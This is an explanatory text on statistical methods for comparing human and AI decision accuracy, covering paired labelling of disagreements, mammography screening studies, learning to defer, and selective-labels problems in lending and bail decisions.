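In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly on its right and wrong answers. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but routing by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The researchers could see this because they had collected unaided human answers to every question. They tested AI assistance only on the 191 questions where the model was least confident, so those results describe only that subset.

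### Labelling only the disagreements

When both parties give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy. To measure the difference, the team needs correct labels only for the items on which the parties disagree.

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 500 items and disagree on 60. A reviewer finds that the person was right on 40 of these and the AI on 20. The person is more accurate by (40 − 20)/500 = 4 percentage points. In general, if only the person is right on *b* of *n* items and only the AI on *c*, then

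difference = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a 95% margin of about 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The paired design's margin of error here is 3.0 points. If people are 85% accurate and the AI is 81% accurate, using a separate sample of 500 items for each party would raise the margin to about 4.6 points, and the result could easily be due to chance. Each sample would need about 1,190 items to match the paired design's precision. The paired design reduces labeling even more, requiring 60 labels compared with 1,000 for the two samples of 500.

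*TRIAGE*, a review of ways to assess medical AI, describes McNemar's test, which uses the same disagreements to check whether two parties differ in accuracy. If the person and the AI were equally accurate, 60 disagreements would split 40 to 20 or more unevenly a little over 1% of the time. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes other confidence intervals for paired results.

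Double annotation also reduces the number of labels replay needs. In the world 2 table, the AI and the moderators disagree on 168 of the 400 retained posts. Labelling those 168 is enough to calculate the full effect of keeping the retained posts, which is (144 − 24)/400 = 30 points.

When a moderator and an AI disagree about whether to remove a post, exactly one of them is right, and the reviewer only has to decide which. When a task has more than two possible answers, both parties can be wrong. For example, an adjuster and an AI may propose different settlements for an insurance claim, neither of them correct. Neither party should get credit for that claim, but a reviewer who can only pick a winner will mark one of them as correct.

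Labelling only the disagreements doesn't show how accurate either party is. Without labels for the 440 agreed items, the person could have been right on anywhere from 8% to 96% of the 500. The team can narrow this range by labelling a random sample of the agreed items. If 70 out of 80 are correct, about 385 of the 440 are, which puts the person's accuracy at 85% and the AI's at 81%. Each figure has a margin of error of six to seven points, while the margin on the difference stays at three.

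Items on which both parties agree can also affect a comparison that uses another score. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) considers F1, which is twice the number of correctly flagged items divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number that deserved flagging. In its example, two classifiers both flag three items out of ten and both pass four. The first flags the remaining three and the second passes them, but only one of these three deserved flagging. The second classifier is therefore more accurate by one item, whatever the truth about the other seven. Suppose four of the ten items deserved flagging. If these include all three items that both classifiers flagged, F1 is 0.80 for the first classifier and 0.86 for the second. If they include only two of those three, F1 is 0.60 for the first and 0.57 for the second, so the ranking reverses.

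A team choosing between two confidence scores for its router needs labels for more than the items where the models disagree, because two models can give identical answers and still differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) made 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labels for the disagreements settled every choice based on accuracy but none based on a measure of how well confidence ranks the errors. With pretrained image classifiers, finding the best confidence score required labels for 68% to 91% of 10,000 images.

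### Keeping the two answers independent

People who see the AI's answer first tend to repeat its mistakes. In one condition of the study by Shi and colleagues, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order and without its confidence, before giving their own. Their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on those it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design this comparison to isolate the effect of assistance, though a second method, using Google's Gemini, showed the same pattern.

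An audit that showed moderators the AI's ruling could go wrong in the same way. With the assisted answers, the share of questions that only people got right falls from 12.7% to about 7.1%, and the best possible accuracy falls from 78.0% to 72.4%. These drops are almost invisible in the averages.

Moderators may also work differently when they know their ruling has no effect. They might hurry, or take unusual care because someone is checking. The team can avoid both problems by putting sampled posts into the ordinary queue, unmarked, and applying the AI's ruling whatever the moderator decides. Moderators should know that some of their rulings go unused, but not which ones. A reassignment audit with replay is more realistic because the moderator's ruling takes effect, but any extra mistakes take effect too. In either design, the moderator should rule while the post is new, using the same inputs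 as the AI.

Mistakes in the reviewer's labels have a large effect because the method relies on so few labels. In the 500-item example, each wrong label moves an item from one party's correct total to the other's, which changes the difference by 0.4 points. If the reviewer can see who gave each answer and wrongly sides with a colleague on ten of the 20 items the AI got right, the person's lead rises from four points to eight. As with replay, using the person's own answers as the correct labels is worse still and would raise the lead to 12 points.

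### Mammograms that two radiologists have read

Breast cancer screening has produced the largest collections of doubly answered items. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements, and the programme then recalls some women for further tests. Researchers can run an AI on the stored images and compare both the radiologists' and the AI's answers with later diagnoses. The radiologists made their decisions during actual screening, without seeing the AI's score, although each knew that a colleague would read the same scan.

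Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, ran a commercial AI that scored 99,489 Norwegian examinations from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Radiologists had found 688 cancers at screening, and another 195 "interval" cancers came to light after screening had ended without a diagnosis. The table shows what would have happened if the AI alone had cleared the low-scoring examinations.

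| Examinations skipped | Cut in reading | Screen-detected cancers missed | Interval cancers among those skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) | 44 |
| Scores 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 64 |

Bergan and colleagues left interval cancers out of these scenarios. This is reasonable for measuring the added harm, because standard screening had not caught those cancers either. But it also leaves out a possible benefit, since the AI gave its top score to 87 of the 195 interval cancers on scans that had led to no diagnosis. The AI gave the same score to 10,406 examinations, about 93% of which involved no cancer, and radiologists who saw the scores might still have dismissed many of the 87.

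### Missed cancers and unnecessary recalls

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) count the cancers among the scans an AI rules out (the gross figure), then subtract those that radiologists also missed (the net figure). For the Norwegian examinations with scores 1 to 5, these figures would be 59 and 15. They applied their framework to 114,229 mammograms from one American institution, 864 of which were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. At one of their two thresholds, the AI ruled out 85,220 scans, or 75%.

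| Scans the AI ruled out | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist had recalled the woman | 141 | 5,803 |
| Radiologist had not recalled her | 82 | 79,194 |

The gross figure is 223 missed cancers and the net figure is 141. The AI's accuracy was 6.6 points higher than the radiologist's, since it alone was right on 5,803 scans and the radiologist alone on 141. But a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall. Ruling out these scans does more good than harm only if missing one cancer is no worse than about 41 unnecessary recalls, before counting the radiologists' time. At the stricter threshold, the AI ruled out 36% of scans, missed a net 30 cancers and avoided 2,444 unnecessary recalls, or about 81 for each net missed cancer.

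Bernstein and colleagues also consider whether radiologists would do better with fewer scans to read, a larger share of which show cancer. If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among the remaining scans, the stricter threshold would lead to no additional missed cancers overall. Bernstein and colleagues use 30% only as an illustration and say that the true rate is unknown. Their counts imply that radiologists would have to find at least 23% of those cancers (30 of 129) to break even. At the looser threshold, radiologists could not break even, because they had missed only 66 cancers among the remaining scans and the AI would miss a net 141.

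The AI, an open model called Mirai, takes only two-dimensional images, while the radiologists also used three-dimensional ones when available. The study therefore compares two ways of handling a scan, which is what a clinic choosing between them needs, but it doesn't show whether the AI or the radiologists would read the same images better.

### Replacing one of the two readers

*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) used 249,402 Danish mammograms to compare three ways of cutting radiologists' reading by about half. Replacing the first reader with the AI did not clearly change the share of cancers detected. Replacing the second reader lowered that share by about 1.5 percentage points, or about 30 cancers. The second readers were more experienced, so the result depended on which person the AI replaced. In the third arrangement,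 the AI alone decided the lowest-risk and highest-risk cases and both radiologists read the rest, which raised the share detected by 1.3 percentage points, or about 27 cancers.

Some of the third-reader decisions needed for these comparisons were never made. If both radiologists had cleared a scan that the AI would have flagged, replacing one of them with the AI would have created a disagreement that no third reader had judged. Elhakim and colleagues simulated those decisions to match the third reader's usual accuracy. Replacing the first reader added almost one percentage point to the share of scans needing a third reader, so they simulated at least 2,500 decisions. Some earlier studies used the second reader's original decision instead, which makes the new arrangement look more like the old one than it would be. Elhakim and colleagues also chose some of the AI's thresholds using the test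 data, which may make the AI look better than it is.

The diagnoses partly depend on the radiologists. In all three arrangements, detection fell for screen-detected cancers and rose for interval cancers. Some of this follows from how the cancers are classified. A cancer counts as screen-detected only if the original readers caught it, so a new arrangement has almost no room to do better on those cases. Some of the AI's correct warnings may also count as false alarms because nobody recalled the woman to check. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* shows that this problem can make the worse test look better.

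In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screens. Programmes with AI found cancer about as often as conventional ones (ratio 1.01, interval 0.96 to 1.07). When programmes used AI to decide which scans people read, recalls fell by 11% and initial readings by 44% to 70%. When AI replaced one reader, the effect on recalls varied widely, depending partly on how each study settled disagreements. The review's table lists nine of the 13 studies as retrospective simulations and two as comparisons of results before and after a clinic introduced AI.

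The other two studies were prospective. In a Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI all read the same 55,581 mammograms, and a warning from the AI could send a scan to the radiologists' consensus meeting. One radiologist plus the AI found 4.70 cancers per 1,000 screens (roughly 261 in total), compared with 4.50 (roughly 250) for two radiologists. Having all three read every scan removes much of the guesswork about disagreements. But because the second radiologist was always there, the study doesn't show how the first would behave without that backup. MASAI, also in Sweden, randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to a process in which the AI's score determined how many radiologists read the scan. It found 6.10 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI and 5.07 without. Because both processes were used in actual screening, the results include the effect of radiologists seeing the AI's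 marks. But each woman went through only one process, so the trial compares averages and can't show how often only one process would have caught a cancer.

### Filling in the human answers with a model

Because human answers are expensive to collect, several research groups have trained models to predict the missing ones in double annotation. Most of this work belongs to learning to defer, a field in which researchers train an AI together with a router that passes some items to people. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train both the AI and the router from samples of an expert's decisions. Standard methods need every expert's answer to every training item. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, instead trained a model of the expert on a few real answers, used it to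 generate the rest, and trained the router on the completed set.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, warn that errors in the generated answers may grow when a router learns from them. Their method trains the AI, the router and the models of the experts together. It first estimates how each expert would probably have answered the items they skipped and which party is best placed to answer each item. It then refits all the models to those estimates and repeats both steps. The table gives accuracy averaged over every possible split of work between the AI and people.

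| Dataset | No answers missing | 30% missing | 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar-100 (two simulated experts) | 75.4 | 73.3 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang (two human experts) | 89.5 | 90.5 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone (eight human experts) | 79.6 | 83.5 | 83.1 |

The router performed almost as well when most of the human answers were missing. On MiceBone it performed better, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute mainly to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. But they removed answers at random, whereas in a delegation record the allocator's choices determine which answers are missing.

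Other methods need fewer human answers because they make stronger assumptions about how people err. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, ask the expert only about items on which the remaining candidate models of the expert's mistakes disagree. According to their bounds, halving the router's permitted error then adds only a roughly fixed number of human answers, whereas with randomly chosen items it roughly quadruples the number needed. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models predicts all the expert's mistakes from the items' features, so it doesn't cover people who sometimes err at random, such as a tired moderator. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, can model an expert from as few as 20 labelled images. Their ten experts were synthetic,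 and each was always right on certain classes of image and always wrong on the others, which makes mistakes unusually easy to predict. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) comes closer to an ordinary delegation record, because it needs only one expert's prediction per item and models the chance that a person would be wrong.

A router can learn from imperfect answers if they are roughly right about which party does better on which kind of item, and its designers can then test it on real human answers. An evaluator who uses imputed answers to judge a past allocation has no such test. Like the direct method of off-policy evaluation, the imputed answers are predictions from the existing record that rely on exchangeability, so they add no evidence to it. Unless the recorded features distinguish the delegated posts from the 400 retained ones, a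 model trained on the retained posts would predict about 80% accuracy for moderators on the delegated posts too, in both world 1 and world 2.

Imputed answers are even less useful for measuring per-item loss. If people are right on 80% of a certain kind of post, a model that fills in the likelier result will mark them right on every such post. *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, by Dervovic and Cashmore, addresses the related problem of missing correct labels by imputing them many times to produce a range of plausible scores. Doing the same with human answers would avoid the false certainty, but it wouldn't show whether moderators fail on the same posts as the AI, because nobody has observed both parties on any delegated post.

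The team can keep the predictions and correct them with a small random sample of real answers, as in the doubly robust estimator. If the model gives moderators an 80% chance of being right on every post, but they are right on 95% of the sampled posts, the estimate becomes 95%. The margin of error is narrower than with the sample alone if the model can tell which posts moderators get wrong, but not if it predicts the same score for every post.

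## Selective labels: outcomes seen only after certain decisions

Double annotation works for moderation because a reviewer can read a post and judge which ruling was right. No reviewer can do that for a refused loan or a detained defendant, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid or the defendant would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem, in which the decisions being evaluated also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes repayment after a refusal as undefined, which is a stronger claim than saying it is unrecorded.

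### Two known decisions and no known outcome

Suppose loan officers decide 1,000 applications and the lender later runs an AI on the same applications, so that the record contains both parties' answers for each one.

| | AI would approve | AI would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approved | 600 loans, 570 repaid | 100 loans, 70 repaid |
| Officer refused | 120, outcome unknown | 180, outcome unknown |

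A decision is correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. The officer and the AI have the same score on the 600 applications they both approved. On the 100 that only the officer approved, the officer was right 70 times and the AI 30 times. Nobody knows how many of the 180 joint refusals were right, but the officer and the AI are either both right or both wrong on each one, so these cases don't affect the comparison.

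The difficulty lies in the 120 applications that the officer refused and the AI would have approved. Exactly one party is right about each of them. If *x* of the 120 applicants would have repaid, the AI makes

(30 − 70) + *x* − (120 − *x*) = 2*x* − 160

more correct decisions than the officers. That could be anything from −160 to +80, so the AI is somewhere between 16 points less accurate and 8 points more accurate. It is ahead only if more than 80 of the 120 would have repaid.

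If these 120 had repaid at the same 95% rate as the 600 whom both parties approved, the AI would be 6.8 points ahead. That relies on the exchangeability assumption again, which is hard to believe here because officers turned the 120 down, perhaps over something an applicant mentioned in the interview. Inferring the missing outcomes from expert agreement, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did for the child-maltreatment hotline, would be circular here. It would label the refused applicants as bad risks because officers refuse them, and so decide the disputed cases in the officers' favor.

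The default rate on approved loans, which is 60 out of 700 (8.6%) for the officers, is no substitute, because an officer can lower it by refusing more applicants. An officer who approved only the ten safest applicants might have no defaults and still be a poor loan officer. A fair comparison must hold the approval rate constant or penalize refusing people who would have repaid.

### Diagnoses that only some patients get

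Medical researchers have a similar problem, called verification bias. A definitive test such as a biopsy is often unpleasant or expensive, so doctors mostly order it for patients whose first test was positive. The first test then appears to miss fewer cases than it does, because few patients with a negative result get the definitive test.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test. Doctors biopsy all 100 who test positive and find 40 cancers. They also biopsy 90 of the 900 who test negative, chosen at random, and find two. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Among the people biopsied, it is 40/42, or 95%. But the 90 biopsies represent 900 people, so the test probably missed about 20 cancers, and its sensitivity is nearer 40/60, or 67%. Specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, is too low among the people biopsied. It is 88/148, or 59%, in that group,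 but about 880/940, or 94%, among everyone tested.

The standard correction is the weighting the insurer used, which assumes exchangeability. If doctors picked out the negative patients who looked unwell, the correction would overstate the number of missed cancers.

Even when that assumption holds, the corrected figure can depend on very few people, in this case two missed cancers. The estimate would have been 80% if the 90 biopsies had found one missed cancer and 57% if they had found three. If the test missed 20 cancers and each had a one-in-ten chance of a biopsy, there is a 12% chance that the biopsies would find none of them, in which case the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers showed in a 2008 simulation study that corrections for verification bias are inadequate when there are this few missed cases. The number of missed cases in the sample matters more than the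 number of patients, and a better test misses fewer cases.

Verification bias is easier to correct than selective labels in lending, because a patient with a negative test either has cancer or doesn't, whereas a refused loan has no repayment outcome to look up. Doctors can find out whether the patient has cancer with a biopsy now or by waiting to see if the patient falls ill. They can also run a review audit, giving the definitive test to a random sample of patients who tested negative. This supplies the missing labels for the sample without changing the first test's result.

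### Contraction: making a lenient judge stricter

Lakkaraju and colleagues compare an algorithm with human decision-makers by using differences in how often people refuse. A lenient judge releases many defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained, so their outcomes are observed. The method, called contraction, starts with the defendants the lenient judge released and lets the algorithm detain more and more of them.

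1. Find the judge with the highest release rate. Suppose this judge decided 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants, 180 of whom failed to return to court.
2. Choose a stricter judge for comparison. This one also decided 1,000 cases and released 700 defendants, 105 of whom failed to return.
3. Have the algorithm rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by predicted risk.
4. Remove the riskiest until 700 remain, so that the release rates match. Suppose 110 of the 200 removed had failed to return.
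5. Compare failures as a share of all cases. The remaining 700 include 70 failures, or 7.0%, against the stricter judge's 10.5%.

The calculation uses only observed outcomes, because all 700 defendants in the algorithm's group were released and the court knows what each of them did. Lakkaraju and colleagues can therefore allow for unrecorded information that influences both the judges' decisions and the defendants' behaviour. With caseloads of this size, the 3.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

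The comparison depends on random assignment of cases to judges. If the most lenient judge handles mostly minor offences, that judge's defendants would fail less often anyway, making the algorithm look better than it is. Judges also have to differ in leniency, and the most lenient one needs a large caseload, since all the algorithm's results come from those cases. If that judge releases 90% of defendants, the results can't show how the algorithm would do if it released 95%.

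Another weakness of contraction is that it evaluates the lenient judge and the algorithm in sequence, because the judge detained 100 defendants before the algorithm ranked anyone. An algorithm working alone might have released some of those 100. Suppose it would have ranked 40 of them among its 700 safest, and that 62 of the other 660 failed. Its total would then be between 62 and 102 failures, depending on how the 40 would have behaved. Even 102 is just below the stricter judge's 105, so the conclusion holds in this example, but it might not if the algorithm would have released a few more of the detained defendants.

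Random assignment is informative even without an algorithm. The lenient judge's record shows that if the court had released all 1,000 defendants, between 180 and 280 would have failed to return. Because cases were assigned at random, the same range applies to the stricter judge's defendants, apart from sampling error. Of the defendants the stricter judge released, 105 failed to return, so between 75 and 175 of the 300 detained would have failed to return too. At least 125 of those detained would therefore have returned, which no one could have learned from the stricter judge's record alone.

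*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) generalizes this reasoning by treating the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, one that changes the decision but is unrelated to the unrecorded features of the case. It criticizes earlier methods that use several decision-makers as largely heuristic, and instead examines when the observed data determine a classifier's error rate. One requirement is that judges decide differently even in cases with the same recorded features. If they all apply the same rule, adding more judges reveals no more outcomes.

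A lender could use contraction on a delegation record if applications were randomly assigned to officers or the AI, because the AI can then be treated as another decision-maker. If the AI approves more applicants than the officers do, the lender can apply any stricter rule to the AI's approved loans and compare the remaining defaults with the officers' defaults.

### Randomizing what the judge sees

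Contraction works only when decision-makers already differ. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead created a difference in a Dane County trial by randomizing whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation, while leaving every decision with a judge. The trial could not show, for either group, how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. But it could still measure how much the recommendation changed the judge's error rate, with sampling error as the only uncertainty.

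Invented figures show how this is possible.

| Per 1,000 hearings | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, no misconduct | 560 | 590 |
| Released on a signature, misconduct | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

A judge can err by releasing someone on a signature who then misbehaves, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved anyway. Errors of the first kind fell from 140 per 1,000 when the judge decided alone to 130 when the judge had a recommendation. Errors of the second kind cannot be observed, but because the groups were formed at random, the same number of people in each, *N* per 1,000, would have behaved if released on a signature. The judge alone demanded cash from *N* − 560 of them, and the judge with a recommendation from *N* − 590, so these errors fell by 30 whatever *N* is. Together, the two kinds of error fell by 40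 per 1,000, or four percentage points.

We can't calculate either error rate exactly because we don't know *N*. The two groups together show only that *N* lies between 590 and 860, so the judge alone was wrong in 17% to 44% of cases and the judge with a recommendation in 13% to 40%. Changing *N* shifts both rates by the same amount, so it cancels when we subtract one rate from the other.

D'Amour shows that the result needs only two figures that lenders and courts may already track. One is the acceptance rate. The other is the failure rate, which is failures as a share of all cases, including the refused ones. If a needless refusal costs *c* times as much as a wrongful acceptance, then

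change in expected cost = (1 + *c*) × change in failure rate − *c* × change in acceptance rate.

In the example, the failure rate fell by one point and the acceptance rate rose by two. With *c* = 1, this gives 2 × (−1) − 2 = −4 points, as before. The choice of *c* needs some thought because the two errors hurt different people. Defaults cost the lender money, while a needless refusal mostly harms the applicant, and that harm never appears in the lender's accounts.

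The same arithmetic works for a reassignment audit. If a lender randomly assigns each application to an officer or the AI and follows that party's decision, the acceptance and failure rates in the two groups give the difference between the parties' error rates, but not either party's own error rate.

The method would fail if the recommendation affected a defendant's conduct other than through the judge's decision, for instance because the judge told the defendant about a high risk score. Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others, and they restricted the analysis to first arrests to make this assumption more credible.

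That left 1,891 cases. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of failing to appear in court, of any new crime and of a new violent crime. The fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. Seeing it did not significantly change the judge's error rate for any of the three kinds of misconduct, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise. The figures come from interim data in one county.

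### Bounds on the algorithm alone

No defendant in the trial had the algorithm as the sole decision-maker. Replay gives its decision in every case, so the comparison with the judge has the same form as the comparison between the loan officers and the AI. D'Amour's simplified formula, for a single group of decisions by people and no other recorded features, gives the width of the range for the difference in expected cost:

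width = (1 + *c*) × share of cases that the person refused and the AI would have accepted.

When both kinds of error count equally, the width of the range is twice that share. For the loan officers it is 2 × 12% = 24 points, which matches the range from −16 to +8. In Dane County, the judge without a recommendation demanded cash bail from 89 people for whom the formula recommended release on a signature. They were 9.4% of the group, so the range is about 19 points wide.

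A wide range can still lie entirely on one side of zero. Its position depends on how many of the 195 people whom the judge released on a signature, against a recommendation the judge had not seen, went on to misbehave, which is on record. If *y* of them did, the algorithm makes 195 − 2*y* more errors than the judge on these cases. On the other 89, it makes anywhere from 89 fewer errors to 89 more. The judge is therefore certainly more accurate if *y* is below 53, or about 27% of the 195.

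Across all 1,891 cases, 18% of people failed to appear, 25% committed a new crime and 5% committed a new violent crime. The table shows what each range would be if the 195 had misbehaved at those rates. The algorithm had flagged them as risky, so their true rates were probably higher, which would shift each range in the algorithm's favour.

| Misconduct | Assumed number among the 195 | Algorithm's error rate minus the judge's (points) |
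|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 35 | +3.8 to +22.7 |
| New crime | 49 | +0.8 to +19.7 |
| New violent crime | 10 | +9.1 to +28.0 |

The trial's actual results follow this pattern. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have needlessly demanded cash much more often than the judge. Its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for new violent crime and, according to their introduction, for failure to appear. They report no such result for new crime in general, where the illustrative range almost reaches zero.

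They also ran a large language model on the cases and found that it would have classified them worse than the judge did. The method needs only an algorithm's decision in each case, so researchers can use it to evaluate a system that had no part in the experiment. But the comparison dates from 2024, and language models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence about current ones.

These findings for violent crime are based on counting a needless demand for cash as at least as serious as a violent crime, which few people would accept. In the illustration with ten violent crimes, the algorithm would have demanded cash from the ten people who committed them, and needlessly from the other 185. If all 89 people in the unseen group would have behaved, the algorithm would have spared them a needless demand, so it would have made 96 more needless demands than the judge. The judge is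 then certainly better only if 96*c* is greater than 10, so a needless demand must count for more than about a tenth of a violent crime. For smaller values of *c*, we can't tell from the data which is better. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide a test that finds the values of *c* for which the evidence favours people, favours the algorithm, or is inconclusive.

Decisions that judges made with a recommendation can narrow the range, even for a comparison with the judge alone. D'Amour explains this with two lending policies, one strict and careful, the other lenient and less careful. Suppose the AI would approve 600 of every 1,000 applicants.

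| Of the 600 per 1,000 the AI would approve | Repaid | Defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officers | 380 | 20 | 200 |
| Lenient officers | 360 | 90 | 150 |

The strict officers' record alone leaves 200 outcomes unknown, and the lenient officers' record alone leaves 150. Because chance divided the applicants, both records describe the same population and can be combined. From the strict officers' record, at least 380 of the 600 would repay, and from the lenient officers' record, at least 90 would default. Only 130 remain unknown, and if both kinds of error count equally, the range is 26 points wide instead of 40 or 30. No method can narrow it further without more assumptions. It would help to know which of the strict officers' successful borrowers the lenient officers would also have approved, but the lenient officers never reviewed those applicants.

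In Dane County, the judge demanded cash despite a recommendation of release for 7.4% of people when the judge had seen the recommendation, and for 9.4% when the judge had not. Using both groups therefore cuts the width from 19 points to 15 or less. Recorded features can narrow it further, because the calculation can use the more informative group for each kind of case.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also use the bounds to decide which cases an algorithm should handle. Their rule leaves each kind of case with the judge unless the algorithm would do better on it even under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. The standard is demanding. If a kind of case had the same proportions as the whole Dane County group, more than 142 of the 195 people released against the recommendation would have to misbehave before the rule assigned those cases to the algorithm. Like Gao and Yin's method, the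 rule favours people when the evidence is weak, so leaving a case with the judge doesn't necessarily mean the judge handles it better.

All these calculations score a decision by what the person would have done if released on a signature. They count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved after that kind of release, including someone who would pay the bail and misbehave anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that judging decisions by both possible outcomes requires stronger assumptions. Lending doesn't have this problem, because an applicant without a loan can't default on it.

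### Finding a fairer algorithm without the missing outcomes

Regulators and courts often ask whether another decision rule would be as accurate and treat groups more equally. The answer can decide a case under American employment law, where a selection procedure can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's needs with less discriminatory impact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies how to answer this question when some outcomes are missing.

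An algorithm can be described by three numbers: its expected loss in each of two groups and the gap between the groups on a measure of fairness. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Selective labels make this hard to check because the missing outcomes affect the errors of both the algorithm and every alternative. Any assumption about those outcomes has to be the same for all of them.

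The problem is easier when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by whether the groups have equal acceptance rates. Acceptance rates can be calculated without outcomes, so only accuracy is uncertain. For this case, Liu and colleagues test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

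Such an improvement can be guaranteed when enough outcomes have been observed. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants, and each includes 100 people with steady incomes who want small loans. In each group, officers approved 90 of these people, and 80 repaid. An algorithm that refuses all 100 makes at least 80 errors per group, while approving them all would make at most 20. Switching from refusal to approval would raise both groups' approval rates equally, so the gap between those rates would not change. But if officers had approved only 30 people in each group and 25 had repaid, refusing everyone would make 25 to 95 errors per group and approving everyone would make 5 to 75. Because these ranges overlap, the lender could not tell from its records which policy is better.

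Under exchangeability and overlap, the data determine the whole frontier, and Liu and colleagues provide a weighted estimator for it. Their October 2026 draft is preliminary and its empirical applications are unfinished, so it isn't yet clear how often real records are complete enough to identify a better algorithm without those assumptions.

### Approving some refused applicants at random

The direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the lender would otherwise refuse, and see who repays. To compare the AI with the officers in the earlier example, the lender needs to sample only the disputed applicants, the 120 in every 1,000 whom an officer refuses and the AI would approve.

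Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications in a year, approves a random 240 of the 1,200 disputed ones, and finds that 192 of those borrowers (80%) repay, with a margin of error of about five points. At this rate, 96 of the 120 disputed applicants in every 1,000 would repay, so the AI makes 2 × 96 − 160 = 32 more correct decisions per 1,000 than the officers. The random approvals narrow the range of −16 to +8 points to an estimate of +3.2, with a margin of error of 1.2 points.

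If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default loses $3,000, the 240 loans earn $96,000 and lose $144,000, so observing their outcomes costs the lender $48,000. With these gains and losses, a loan is expected to be profitable only if the chance of repayment is above 86%. The disputed applicants fall short of this, and so do the 100 whom only the officers approved, 70% of whom repaid. The AI is more accurate than the officers, but the lender would make more money by approving only applicants whom both accept than by following either one. This calculation leaves out the loss to people who would have repaid but are turned away under that policy. Per 1,000 applicants, there are about 166 such people among those whom only one party would approve (96 for the AI and 70 for the officers), plus any among the 180 whom both refuse.

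A lender can reduce the cost by sampling mostly from applicants who only just missed approval, provided it weights the results accordingly. Making the trial loans smaller is less satisfactory, because someone who can repay $500 may not be able to repay $5,000. The lender also has to wait until the loans are repaid or default, and it may have replaced the AI by then. Borrowers share the risk, since those who default may end up with debts and a damaged credit record because of a loan that an officer had thought unwise.

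The objections to random release are usually overwhelming in bail cases. It would free people whom a judge considered dangerous, and any victims would have had no say in the experiment. If the Dane County rate of 5% applied, about 1,000 such releases would be needed to observe 50 violent crimes, and those crimes would be the data the experiment was designed to collect. The law may also require a judge to make each decision, and Ben-Michael and colleagues designed their trial to respect that constraint. A court could randomize only the cases that a judge considers evenly balanced. This would be easier to defend, but it would leave the algorithm untested on the defendants whom the judge firmly intended to detain.
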